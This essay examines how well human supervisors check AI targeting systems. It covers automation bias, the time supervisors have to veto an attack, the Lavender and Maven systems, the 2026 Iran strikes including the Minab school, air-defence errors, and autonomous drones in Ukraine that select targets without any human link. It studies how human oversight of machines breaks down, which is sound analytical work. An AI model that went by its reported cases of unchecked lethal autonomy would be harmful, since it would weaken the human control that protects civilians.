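People tend to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It is well known in baggage screening. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, described by Mueller and colleagues, people comparing pairs of faces missed about 25 per cent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern with fingerprints, where a missed mismatch can implicate an innocent person.

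Someone who has answered "match" forty times in a row needs less evidence to say it again. This is sensible if all mistakes are equally serious, but terrible if each missed mismatch is an attack on the wrong person. When 90 per cent of pairs match, a person who always says "match" will be right 90 per cent of the time but will miss every mismatch.

The size of the effect is in some doubt. Kokje and colleagues compared blocks of trials in which 50, 10 and 5 per cent of the pairs were mismatches, with software advising throughout. People were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. The 10 and 5 per cent blocks contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy. Unlike Papesh and Goldinger, Kokje's team also did not tell participants after each answer whether they were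 right, which may have left them less aware of how rare mismatches were. *You shall not pass* (2020), however, argues that laboratory studies probably understate the problem. Its participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when that kind made up 20 per cent of the pairs, while perhaps fewer than one traveller in a hundred presents a fake ID.

Whether a supervisor is more likely to wrongly reject or wrongly approve the machine's flags depends on how many of them are false. When software identifies people at long range, more than half of its flags may be false, and a supervisor who spends all day rejecting those may start rejecting true ones. As the software improves and false flags become rarer, the greater danger becomes that the supervisor will approve a false one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias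 errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

A better machine can still be worth having. Suppose a machine wrongly flags 99 targets and the supervisor misses 25 per cent of these errors, so about 25 wrong attacks go ahead. If an improved version wrongly flags only ten and the supervisor misses half, five go ahead. Fewer people are in danger, but the supervisor now stops five wrong attacks instead of about 74. An army that justified the improved machine by citing the supervisor's old record would badly overstate the protection the check provides.

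### When the drone gives a reason

Having the machine explain its decisions seems a natural way to give the supervisor something to assess. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), using drones that search for missing people. They showed one video of a recorded mission to each of 78 online workers, and all five videos to seven people with drone experience. The screen combined a map, the drones' video and short statements of what each drone had detected and how it was responding.

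In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. Online workers who saw this mission correctly reported an average of 23 per cent of what was going on, compared with 62.5 per cent for those who saw a drone respond correctly to mist. Most of the first group said they had looked at the video or wanted to, but many found it hard to make out objects in it.

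Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because every recording, including the one with the false sighting, came with some kind of explanation. They have somewhat better evidence that too much detail distracts people. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64 per cent of workers given brief explanations understood both events, compared with 48 per cent of those given detailed ones, though the groups were small.

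The statement "tracking because a person was detected" gives a supervisor no new evidence because it only repeats the label. A close-up of the detected object is more useful because the supervisor can check the label against it and disagree, provided the object is large enough to recognise.

### How many wrong identifications a supervisor stops

Suppose 10,000 people pass under a drone's camera and 100 of them are lawful targets. The machine flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. A supervisor reviews all 189 flags.

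A careful supervisor rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones. The attacks that go ahead are then

90 × 0.90 = 81 on lawful targets, and 99 × 0.20 ≈ 20 on other people.

A deferential supervisor rejects only 20 per cent of the false flags and 2 per cent of the true ones:

90 × 0.98 ≈ 88 on lawful targets, and 99 × 0.80 ≈ 79 on other people.

| Who decides | Lawful targets approved | Other people approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
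|---|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| Machine and careful supervisor | 81 | 20 | 20% |
| Machine and deferential supervisor | 88 | 79 | 47% |

A human approves every attack in both arrangements. The careful supervisor spares 79 people but misses nine targets, while the deferential one spares 20 and misses two. An inspector reading the records might not notice the difference, because the deferential supervisor still rejects about 11 per cent of the machine's suggestions. That could look like healthy independence to someone who didn't know that more than half of the suggestions were wrong.

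Of the attacks the careful supervisor approves, one in five is still wrong, and that proportion rises when lawful targets are scarcer. If only ten of the 10,000 people were lawful targets, the machine would flag nine of them and about 100 others. The same supervisor would approve about eight lawful attacks and 20 wrong ones, so 71 per cent of approvals would be wrong, even though neither the machine nor the supervisor had become less accurate.

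These rejection rates are invented, and real ones could be worse. The students shown drone stills recognised 48 per cent of true matches and rejected 73 per cent of false ones. If the 100 lawful targets were particular individuals and a supervisor did only as well as those students, the supervisor would approve 43 of the targets and 27 other people, and would reject more than half of the machine's correct identifications. The students had not been shown a machine's answer, and their false matches had not been selected by software for similarity.

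### When the machine and the supervisor make the same mistakes

For someone who is not a lawful target, the chance of wrongly getting past both checks is

(chance that the machine flags them) × (chance that the supervisor approves them, given that the machine has flagged them).

For the careful supervisor this is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or about 20 people in 9,900. The condition in the second bracket is easy to overlook, but it matters. The machine flags passers-by who look like fighters, often because they are carrying something long or because the picture is bad, and a human viewer is also likely to get these people wrong. Suppose an army tests its supervisors on clips of ordinary passers-by and finds that they mistake 2 per cent of them for fighters. It might then multiply 0.01 by 0.02 and expect only two wrong approvals. This would be correct if the supervisors' errors were independent of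 the machine's, meaning that a supervisor was no more likely to be wrong about a flagged passer-by than about any other.

Some evidence from face recognition supports this. Mueller and colleagues cite Carragher and Hancock's finding that people and software tended to err on the same pairs of faces. In Mueller and colleagues' own experiments, people's judgments of how alike two photographs of the same person looked correlated moderately with the program's scores (about 0.5). The correlation was weaker for photographs of different people, but there were only 16 such pairs. The errors therefore overlap only partly, so human review should catch some of the machine's mistakes.

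Adding a second supervisor may not catch the rest. If the careful supervisor rejects 79 of the 99 false flags because they are obvious mistakes, such as a man with a ladder, and approves the other 20 because those people look exactly like fighters from the air, a second supervisor with the same 80 per cent record would approve all 20 for the same reason. The second check would cut the 20 to four only if the two supervisors' errors were independent. Only different evidence, such as another camera angle or a report from someone on the ground, would help.

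The supervisor's judgment also has to be accurate, not just independent of the machine's. A coin toss is independent of the machine, but it would reject half of the true flags along with half of the false ones. A supervisor looking at a face ten pixels wide may do little better. The check is most useful when the supervisor is good at the task and makes different mistakes from the machine.

The machine's label makes the supervisor's judgment harder, because a wrong label gives them a reason to make an error they would not have made alone. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes an experiment by O'Toole and colleagues in which people and algorithms judged pairs of faces separately, and their combined answers were nearly perfect. But the people had not seen the algorithms' answers, whereas a supervisor would normally have seen the machine's.

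Carragher and Hancock later tested whether people who see the machine's answers at least catch its more obvious mistakes. One group worked with a program whose wrong answers fell on pairs of faces that people find easy to judge, and another with a program whose wrong answers fell on hard pairs. The two groups did equally well, according to Mueller and colleagues, even though the first group should have corrected more of the errors. This suggests that supervisors may let through even mistakes they would have avoided if they had looked at the picture before seeing the machine's answer.

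## How much time a supervisor has before the weapon fires

Hua and colleagues found that people comparing faces rely more on a machine's answer when they are hurried. How rushed a supervisor is depends largely on when the system prompts them for a decision.

With *approval before firing*, the weapon does not fire until the supervisor approves. The software sets no deadline, but circumstances often limit the supervisor's time. For example, the figure by the convoy's road may be nearing a village, or thirty other proposed targets may be waiting for review.

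With a *veto window*, the weapon fires after a set interval unless someone stops it. The supervisor's time starts when the software selects a target, whether or not the supervisor is looking at the screen. It ends at the last moment a command can still stop the attack, which for an unguided shell is the moment of firing.

With *approval of a target list*, the supervisor decides hours or days before the attack. They may have time to read the whole file, ask for new pictures and consult a lawyer, but the information can become outdated between approval and the attack.

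### What has to fit into fifteen seconds

Suppose a drone gives its supervisor fifteen seconds to veto an attack, the same length as the warning in Trabucco's fictional case. The times in this table are illustrative, since real ones depend on the radio link, the display and the weapon.

| Step | Supervisor already watching this video | Supervisor busy with another alert |
|---|---|---|
| The picture travels from the drone to the screen | 2 s | 2 s |
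| The supervisor notices the alert | 1 s | 5 s |
| The supervisor looks at the figure and its surroundings | 5 s | 5 s |
| The supervisor decides | 3 s | 3 s |
| The supervisor presses "stop" and the command reaches the drone | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 13 s | 17 s |

Both supervisors decide equally quickly to stop the attack, but the first supervisor's command arrives two seconds before the drone would have fired, and the second's arrives two seconds after it has fired.

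Both spend eight seconds looking and deciding. If the picture is sharp, that may be enough time to see that the "rifle" is a ladder, but not to replay the previous ten minutes or ask somebody on the ground who the figure is. A short veto window can therefore catch mistakes that are obvious in the picture, but few others.

Doubling the window from 15 to 30 seconds more than doubles the time for judgement, because the delays stay the same. For a supervisor who is already watching, the delays take five seconds, leaving at most 10 seconds for judgement in a 15-second window and 25 in a 30-second one.

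Approval before firing can become just as rushed if enough targets arrive. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that US Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A commander who had to approve all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on the files. Probasco does not say how units would divide the work, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

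### How an approval goes stale

If the supervisor takes 13 seconds to approve an attack and the missile flies for another 20, the picture that prompted the alert is 33 seconds old at impact. A person can walk about 45 metres in that time. A guided missile can follow them, but they may have walked into a group of children, or put down their rifle and raised both hands. If the supervisor approved the attack from a recording made an hour earlier, the person may have gone home, and somebody else may be standing in the same place.

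Attackers can keep an identification current by tracking the person continuously or by taking a fresh look just before firing.

| What has changed | What continuous tracking adds | What a fresh look adds |
|---|---|---|
| The person has moved | Their present position | A figure in view, who may be someone else |
| Another person has taken their place | Protection against the mix-up, if the track never broke or swapped | A correction, if the viewer can tell the two people apart |
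| The person has surrendered or been wounded | Little, unless somebody is also watching what they do | A chance to see it, if the signs are visible |
| Civilians have joined them | Little, if the camera has zoomed in on one figure | A view of those in the open, but not of those behind a wall |

An unbroken track and a fresh look at the target can't fully replace each other. Viewers can rarely recognise a stranger from drone footage, so a fresh look usually can't re-identify the person once the track has broken. An unbroken track shows that the target is still the same person, but not that attacking them is still lawful.

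The supervisor also has to look early enough to act. Even the attentive supervisor in the first table needs 13 seconds, so noticing the two children in the Kabul footage nine seconds before the launch would have been too late. A child was also visible two minutes before the launch, and noticing that child then would have left plenty of time.

Buildings don't move, so an approved list of them stays accurate for longer, but its entries can still go out of date. Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts had to confirm each entry in the army's target bank with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. The Washington Post reported this in a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

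### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most widely repeated figure for a supervisor's time, about 20 seconds per target, comes from an April 2024 article by +972 and Local Call on the Israeli army's use of Lavender in the war in Gaza. The software reportedly scored people by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. One source said they normally used the 20 seconds to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male before authorising a bombing, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). The article said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or why the software had marked each person.

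Checking a target's sex catches a mistake only when the machine has picked out a woman. If Lavender wrongly ranked a male civil servant as a fighter, the check would miss the error however long the supervisor spent on it.

The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) denies this account in a statement last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says a listing in it cannot by itself justify an attack. Under its procedures, an analyst examines the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides on each strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who similarly call such tools a "very preliminary" part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later review the recommendations in a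 "target room".

If that is right, the 20 seconds may have been one step among several. But the army's statement describes only what its rules require. It includes no review times or figures for how many suggestions analysts rejected, so it is weak evidence against a claim that officers skipped the rules.

The Post's investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, complicates both accounts. It found that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system, Habsora (the Gospel in English), could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

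This later investigation casts doubt on 20 seconds as a typical review time, but it supports much of what +972 reported about how little the weakest checks covered. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

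A rough calculation suggests that understaffing was not the main reason for weak checks. The army announced on 2 November 2023 that Habsora had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day since 7 October. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in its target centre. If each had spent eight hours a day vetting only those targets, every target could have received about five hours of one soldier's time. The true figure must be lower, since some of the soldiers did other work and analysts also had to review suggestions that never became targets. But it would have to be several hundred times lower before the workload alone forced anyone to spend just 20 seconds on a target.

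More time would not have solved every problem. Soldiers used face recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active in the group. Senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not tell which ones needed closer review.

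### What Maven speeds up

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Analysts review the software's labels, and a user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen.

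In exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that used more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reports this as a gain in efficiency. The live rounds in these exercises hit practice targets, and the comparison doesn't show how many false identifications the 20 people would have caught.

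CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. On those proportions, a 100-minute job included about three minutes of analysis, so the job could be cut to ten minutes without shortening the analysis.

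The margin disappears if targeting keeps getting faster. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added another fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the 100-minute job takes two minutes, which is less than the analysis alone used to take. To finish that quickly, either the software has to do some of the analysis or people have to do less of it.

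### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent longer on each one because they can work in parallel and staff can prepare files before a war starts. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of one person's attention would take 125 people working a single eight-hour shift. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

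Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports both remarks. He did not say in either remark what information people had when they decided. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had exceedingly little time to check that targets were legitimate, but gave no figure.

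According to a UN fact-finding mission, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab on the first morning of the war. The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children; other counts range from 156 to at least 175. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the military's internal review. Military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and Maven included it among its recommended targets. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The military's civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the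 team's role.

An intelligence analyst had noticed the error years earlier and recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. American personnel had also ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN*.

Accounts of the machine's part in the Iran school strike have shifted. In April, Küsters and Conradie (2026) wrote in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that it appeared increasingly certain that Claude, Anthropic's language model built into Maven, had identified the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people instead, and Bloomberg's account points to the old record. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

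A few more minutes with the same file would probably not have saved the school. Satellite pictures showed that somebody had added walls and a separate entrance, but as Semafor notes, reviewers who did not compare new pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt the record. The supervisor of a target list needs time to obtain recent evidence and compare it with whatever first put the target on the list. Maven's speed could leave more time for that comparison, or it could lead to a strike based on an old mistake sooner. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in earlier wars often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

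### Two mistakes in air defence

Air-defence crews have the strongest reason to hurry, because what they are looking at may be about to kill them.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects that its radar tracks. On 23 March, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed their battery was the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. A British military inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days later, a Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

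The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, and the Vincennes shot the airliner down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but it may be more accurate to say that the crew, under great stress, misread or did not use the correct data the system displayed.

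A crew can't know beforehand whether it should trust the machine less, which might have saved the Tornado, or more, which might have saved the airliner. A quick second check of one fact that distinguishes an attacker from a harmless aircraft would have helped in both cases. For the Tornado, that fact was whether it stayed on the course of an incoming missile, and for the airliner, whether it was climbing or descending. Reading an altitude twice takes a few seconds. Waiting for a flight path to change takes longer, and the crew may not survive the wait if the object is a missile.

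### When waiting costs lives

Commanders have a serious argument for speed. In the first days of the 2026 war, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. Within about ten days, its drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile attacks by 90 per cent, according to General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer. At least seven American service members had died, some in a drone attack on a site in Kuwait. If US forces had destroyed the launchers more slowly, more people would probably have died. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues more broadly in the Post's investigation that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties.

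The argument is strong for a launcher that is about to fire. Let *q* be the chance that an extra minute of checking reveals a false identification, and *H* the number of people a wrong attack would kill. Let *r* be the chance that a real enemy attacks during that minute, and *L* the number of people that attack would kill. On average, waiting saves lives if

*q* × *H* > *r* × *L*

Suppose *q* is 2 per cent and either kind of attack would kill four people. If a loaded launcher has a 30 per cent chance of firing within the minute, waiting saves 0.08 lives on average and loses 1.2, so the crew should fire. If the target is a barracks with a one in a thousand chance of launching an attack in that minute, waiting saves the same 0.08 lives and loses 0.004, so the crew should wait. These numbers are invented, and the formula counts every death equally, which some commanders would dispute. But the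 average number of lives lost by waiting can differ by a factor of hundreds between two targets on the same list, so the need to fire quickly at launchers doesn't justify rushing attacks on buildings.

The claim that speed shortens wars has less support. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This doesn't refute Misztal, since the war might have gone worse with slower targeting, but it shows that an army can strike most of its targets quickly without ending the war. Faster targeting hasn't clearly protected civilians either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

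Automation can also give a supervisor more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that software that processes warnings faster could give leaders longer to think in a nuclear crisis. An army would get the same benefit in targeting if it used some of the time saved to check targets, rather than using it all for more strikes.

After Minab, US Central Command strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. It still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a person has to follow up the warning and change the record.

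## Weapons out of contact and footage reviewed after the strike

A supervisor can use a few spare seconds to check a target only while the drone can send pictures and receive commands. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the radio link, and crews sometimes switch the radio off so that the enemy can't trace it. Both armies in Ukraine avoid jamming by steering some drones through a long optical fibre, but the fibre limits the range and can snap. A weapon with no link follows the settings its users chose before launch. People can't check it again until after the attack, which may leave nothing to examine.

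Losing contact matters least when a person has already chosen the target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, machine vision was until recently used at scale only in the last stretch of an attack, to lock on to a target an operator had picked. If jamming cuts the link five seconds before impact, the operator's approval is only five seconds old. But Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, relays intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves, which means nobody has seen the target when the weapon commits to it.

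### What people can set before launch

Users can limit such a weapon by setting a target profile, an area, a time limit, a maximum number of attacks and rules for breaking off. Most of these limits appear in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, and the group recommended similar ones in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

A rough calculation shows how the limits work. Suppose a weapon searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours. At the start there are *D* civilians per square kilometre, and *R* more per square kilometre arrive each hour. If the weapon looks at each of them once and wrongly matches a share *f* to its profile, the average number of wrong matches is

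*A* × (*D* + *R* × *T*) × *f*

If *D* = 2, *R* = 3 and *f* = 1 per cent, a one-hour search of four square kilometres covers 20 civilians and produces 0.2 wrong matches on average, or one in every five missions. A 20-minute search of one square kilometre covers three civilians and produces 0.03 wrong matches on average. The smaller, shorter search therefore reduces wrong matches by about 85 per cent using the same software.

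The weak point is the estimate of who is in the search area. If a bus with 30 passengers stops inside the smaller area, the weapon assesses 33 civilians and the average rises to 0.33, which is worse than the larger search. With a communications link, a supervisor might see the bus and call off the mission. Allowing the weapon only one attack would limit the damage, but it could still attack a passenger.

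Rules for breaking off an attack are useful only if the weapon can detect when they apply. It can easily stop at a boundary or when a timer runs out, but a rule to break off if a child is near the target requires software that recognises children, including those half hidden by a wall. Designers also have to decide what a supervised weapon does when it loses contact. It can fly home, crash in an empty field or carry on with the attack. If it carries on, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link.

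### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

According to its owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian company tested a weapon in mid-2024 that had hardly any limits except the area it operated in. He described the test to New Scientist in June 2026, at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. The drones had no video feed or other connection to their operators.

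The company learned the result by sending piloted drones to the area afterwards. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that his company had not repeated the trial.

The story rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants Ukraine to change its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, as Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes. That gives him a reason to advertise what the drones can do, though he was also admitting to something the rules now prohibit. The test may not be the only one. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces are testing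 systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

Before the launch, a supervisor could have checked whether any civilians remained in the area and where Ukrainian troops were. If the drones were to attack everything they found, those people's protection depended almost entirely on that check. Even a perfect check would not have protected Russian soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, because the attack area could not be drawn to exclude them.

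Nobody could supervise the drones during the attack. The later inspection could confirm that there were bodies and a wrecked truck, and perhaps that the dead wore Russian uniforms. It could not show whether the soldiers had raised their hands or, on a busy front, even whether these drones had killed them. The attack used ten drones, but only three targets are known. The other drones may have hit the same targets, crashed, or killed somebody the pilots didn't find.

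### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where its software was meant to pick the final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Investigators believe it was searching for propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

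Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for thinking nobody was steering. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. That drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code for the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs of recovered hardware.

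This is good evidence that the drone flew without a supervisor, since a drone with no antenna can't receive commands. It is weaker evidence of what the software did in the last few seconds, because the code shows what the drone could recognise but not whether it had selected a tank as its target before it hit the wall. The findings also come from one side in the war, and neither of the two wrecks that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters was the drone that killed the three people.

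A petrol station is a fixed target, so Russian planners had time to check whether this one had any military use. They could have seen the apartment building beside it in a satellite picture, and they could have expected people to be sheltering nearby because the drones came in waves. They could not have known before launch who would be standing below that wall.

An operator with live video might have steered round the building. But a supervisor whose only task was to check the machine's identification could have correctly confirmed that the object ahead was a propane tank, and the three people would still have died. They died because the attackers chose a petrol station in a city and the weapon's navigation failed.

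It is also unclear how far the machine chose the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim" (*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). According to the other accounts, they also selected a particular petrol station. Russia might therefore argue that people had determined the target, so the weapon was not autonomous under the Geneva group's definition.

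### What a later review can do

Reviewing an attack can't save anyone it killed. Armies and outside investigators still have several uses for a review, and each needs different evidence.

| Purpose | Evidence needed | What is missing if the weapon had no link |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harm | Who was there and what happened to them, from witnesses, hospitals and visits to the site | The weapon's video of the attack |
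| Correcting the system | The images, scores and software version behind the match | Nearly everything, unless the weapon's computer survives and the army recovers it |
| Assigning responsibility | What people knew, what limits they set and who gave the order | Little about those decisions, if the army keeps its launch records |
| Scoring accuracy | The true status of the people the weapon attacked and of those it passed over | Most of what it saw, especially the people it passed over |

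*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that weapons without a communications link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. This is true of the weapon's last minutes but less so of the orders, because an army can record the target profile, the boundaries and the intelligence behind them before launch. Those records may be the best evidence of whether a commander was careless.

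Correcting the software is harder. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian developers would have needed the drone's data to find the fault, but they had lost the drone. Ukraine had the drone's computer and could read it only because it was not encrypted. When an army encrypts its weapons to protect their secrets, it also keeps the data from the people best placed to investigate them.

The delay in finding faults also matters. Suppose a software fault causes one wrong attack in every 50 launches, and an army launches 100 weapons a day. If the army takes 30 days to discover and fix the fault, it will have caused 60 wrong attacks by then. Crews with live video might have noticed a problem on the first day.

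### The deaths that overhead video missed

Even when they can still communicate with a weapon, armies often look for civilian harm in the same kind of overhead video that guided the attack. Larry Lewis, an adviser on civilian harm, compared video assessments from Afghanistan with later investigations on the ground. In most of the cases he examined, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties after reviewers of the video had found none. His *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (2014) uses the Afghan experience to question the low official estimates of civilian casualties in Pakistan, where American investigators could seldom visit the site of a strike.

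Reporters have found similar gaps in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (The New York Times Magazine, 2017). About one in five of the strikes they attributed to the American-led coalition had killed civilians. The coalition's figures implied one in 157.

Khan later obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties, which The New York Times examined in *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021). Military investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The files listed misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured.

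The military's and the newspaper's counts of civilian deaths differed most for Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that US forces bombed in July 2016. The military first reported killing 85 fighters, and later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among them. The newspaper found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers.

Neither body of work gives a total for the deaths that reviewers missed because they relied on video. Lewis's comparison is the more direct evidence, because the newspaper's figures measure the Pentagon's whole procedure, which also rejected reports for other reasons, such as finding no matching strike in its logs. Investigators on the ground also make mistakes. Relatives may not know, or may not admit, that a dead man was a fighter, and reporters cannot reach every site. But such mistakes seem unlikely to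 explain most of a 31-fold difference.

Video misses people hidden by roofs and rubble, and anyone who dies after the camera has moved on. Confirmation bias can also lead reviewers to count the bodies they see as fighters. The Kabul strike team went back to its footage when reports of civilian deaths arrived. If no such report reaches the army, it can record a false match as a success. The software then looks more accurate than it is, and nobody has a reason to correct it.

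### Whether limits and later review amount to control

The governments in Geneva have not settled this question. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked whether people can exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" indirectly, before the system selects its target. A United Nations transcript includes Türkiye's statement on the group's final report. In Türkiye's view, the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

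Supporters of this reading can point out that armies have long fired weapons they could not call back. Since the 1980s, some Tomahawk cruise missiles have navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images. A commander who sends a weapon to attack radars in an empty valley for twenty minutes has made a real decision about what it may hit, and probably a better informed one than a supervisor with three seconds and a blurred image. Requiring a live link also creates risks, since the enemy may trace the signal to the crew or jam it to protect the radar.

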